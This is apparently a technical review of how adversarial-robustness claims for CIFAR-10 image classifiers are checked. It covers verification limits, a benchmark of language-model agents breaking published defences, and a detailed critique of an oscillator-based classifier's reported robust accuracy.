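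An exact verifier would split the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0. The network is linear in each case, and the lowest score in each is 0.05, so the proof succeeds and the gap closes. But the number of cases can double with every unit that may switch on or off within the ball. Twenty such units can give about a million cases, and a standard 18-layer CIFAR-10 network has more than half a million ReLU units. Efficient verifiers can rule out many cases together, but not nearly enough for networks of this size.

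Talluri's toolkit offers this kind of verification only for networks with fewer than a million weights, while the record CIFAR-10 network has about 365 million. Verifiers can also be wrong. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a 2025 test by He and colleagues that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Verification is therefore most useful for checking attacks on small networks, where an evaluator can see exactly which examples an attack misses. An attack that does well on small networks may still fail on a large one with less helpful gradients.

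### Can AI agents design the attacks?

An adaptive attack, the most demanding check on a robustness figure, mainly requires expert time, so an AI agent that could design one would make the check much easier to run. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, measures how often agents built on language models can break published defences. It includes simplified exercises and researchers' real code.

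According to Talluri's summary, one agent broke 75% of the defences in the exercises but 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercise defences and 21% of the real ones. The ranking reversed between the two kinds of code, so the exercises were a poor guide to success on real defences. Talluri attributes the difficulty of real code to complex libraries, software versions and dependence on the surrounding system.

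These results date from early 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. Even a modest success rate is useful, because a successful attack is easy to confirm. But a failed attack by an agent that breaks only a fifth of real defences is very weak evidence that a defence is sound.

### Applying the checks to oscillatory predictive learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) claims high robustness without either method, using a classifier built from artificial oscillators. Each oscillator is a direction that starts out random and that the network updates in several steps, based on the image and neighbouring oscillators. Before learning the labels, the network learns to use one altered view of an image to predict its own features for another.

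On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% accuracy under AutoAttack's randomised version, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and gradients averaged over 20 draws. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 1/358 of the number used for the record adversarially trained network. If the robustness is real, this method would achieve it with far less computation.

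| Check | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Attack on the full model | Yes |
| Accuracy at growing budgets | No |
| More steps | PGD: 79.80% at 10 steps, 77.90% at 20, 76.51% at 50, 76.10% at 100 |
| More restarts | Five throughout, with no comparison |
| Output-only attack | Square Attack: 81.81% |
| Transfer attack | From a normally trained 50-layer network: 70.59% |
| Adaptive attack | Averaging over random draws, but no attack designed for the oscillators |
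| Repeated training | Five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points |

Several results support the robustness figure. The PGD curve is nearly flat by 100 steps, and Square Attack does worse than the gradient attacks, as expected when gradients are useful. But the comparison with Square Attack is less informative than usual because the random starting directions can also weaken that attack.

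The transfer attack shows most clearly that the white-box attacks missed many adversarial examples. The attacker computed it on an ordinary network, without access to the oscillators, yet it left accuracy six points lower than AutoAttack did. If the tests used all 10,000 images, sampling error is under one point on each figure. For ℓ2 attacks, accuracy was also lower under transfer (78.52%) than under 100-step PGD (82.11%).

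Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower robust accuracy further. But their headline figure is 76.63%, even though they found an upper bound of 70.59% in their own tests. That bound is below the 73.71% achieved by the record-holding adversarially trained network.

Counting an image as robust only if it survives both attacks would probably lower the figure again. AutoAttack broke about 10% of the test images and the transfer attack about 16%. Accuracy under both would be about 71% if the transfer attack also broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and about 60% if the two attacks broke entirely different images.

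The transfer result also reduces the apparent benefit of the predictive training. Under AutoAttack, the same kind of oscillator network was 64.98% accurate without this training and 11.65 points more accurate with it. The network without it was more accurate under transfer (67.05%) than under AutoAttack, as expected. The gain is 5.6 points when each network is judged by its lowest accuracy. Some of the original gain may have come from gradients becoming harder to follow.

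The paper presents its result as an improvement on DiffPure, which scored 71.29% under the same version of AutoAttack. Later attacks reduced DiffPure's score to about 46%, so this version of AutoAttack can greatly overstate the accuracy of a randomised defence. It also leaves out the targeted attack in the standard suite.

Robustness also varied greatly with small changes in the set-up. Giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but lowered robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators can't easily move in the directions an attack needs. Alternatively, the gradients may mislead attacks only in the two-dimensional version. In the appendix, two runs listed with identical settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. One of the entries may be a misprint, but if both are right, training is much less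 stable than one would expect from the standard deviation of 0.76 points.

A test with an unlimited perturbation budget would take little compute and could reveal a failing attack. The paper also describes a variant without random starting directions, which scored 76.81% under the same randomised version of AutoAttack. Because this variant is deterministic, an evaluator could run the full standard suite on it, including the targeted attack, and then try to bypass the oscillators' gradients with BPDA.
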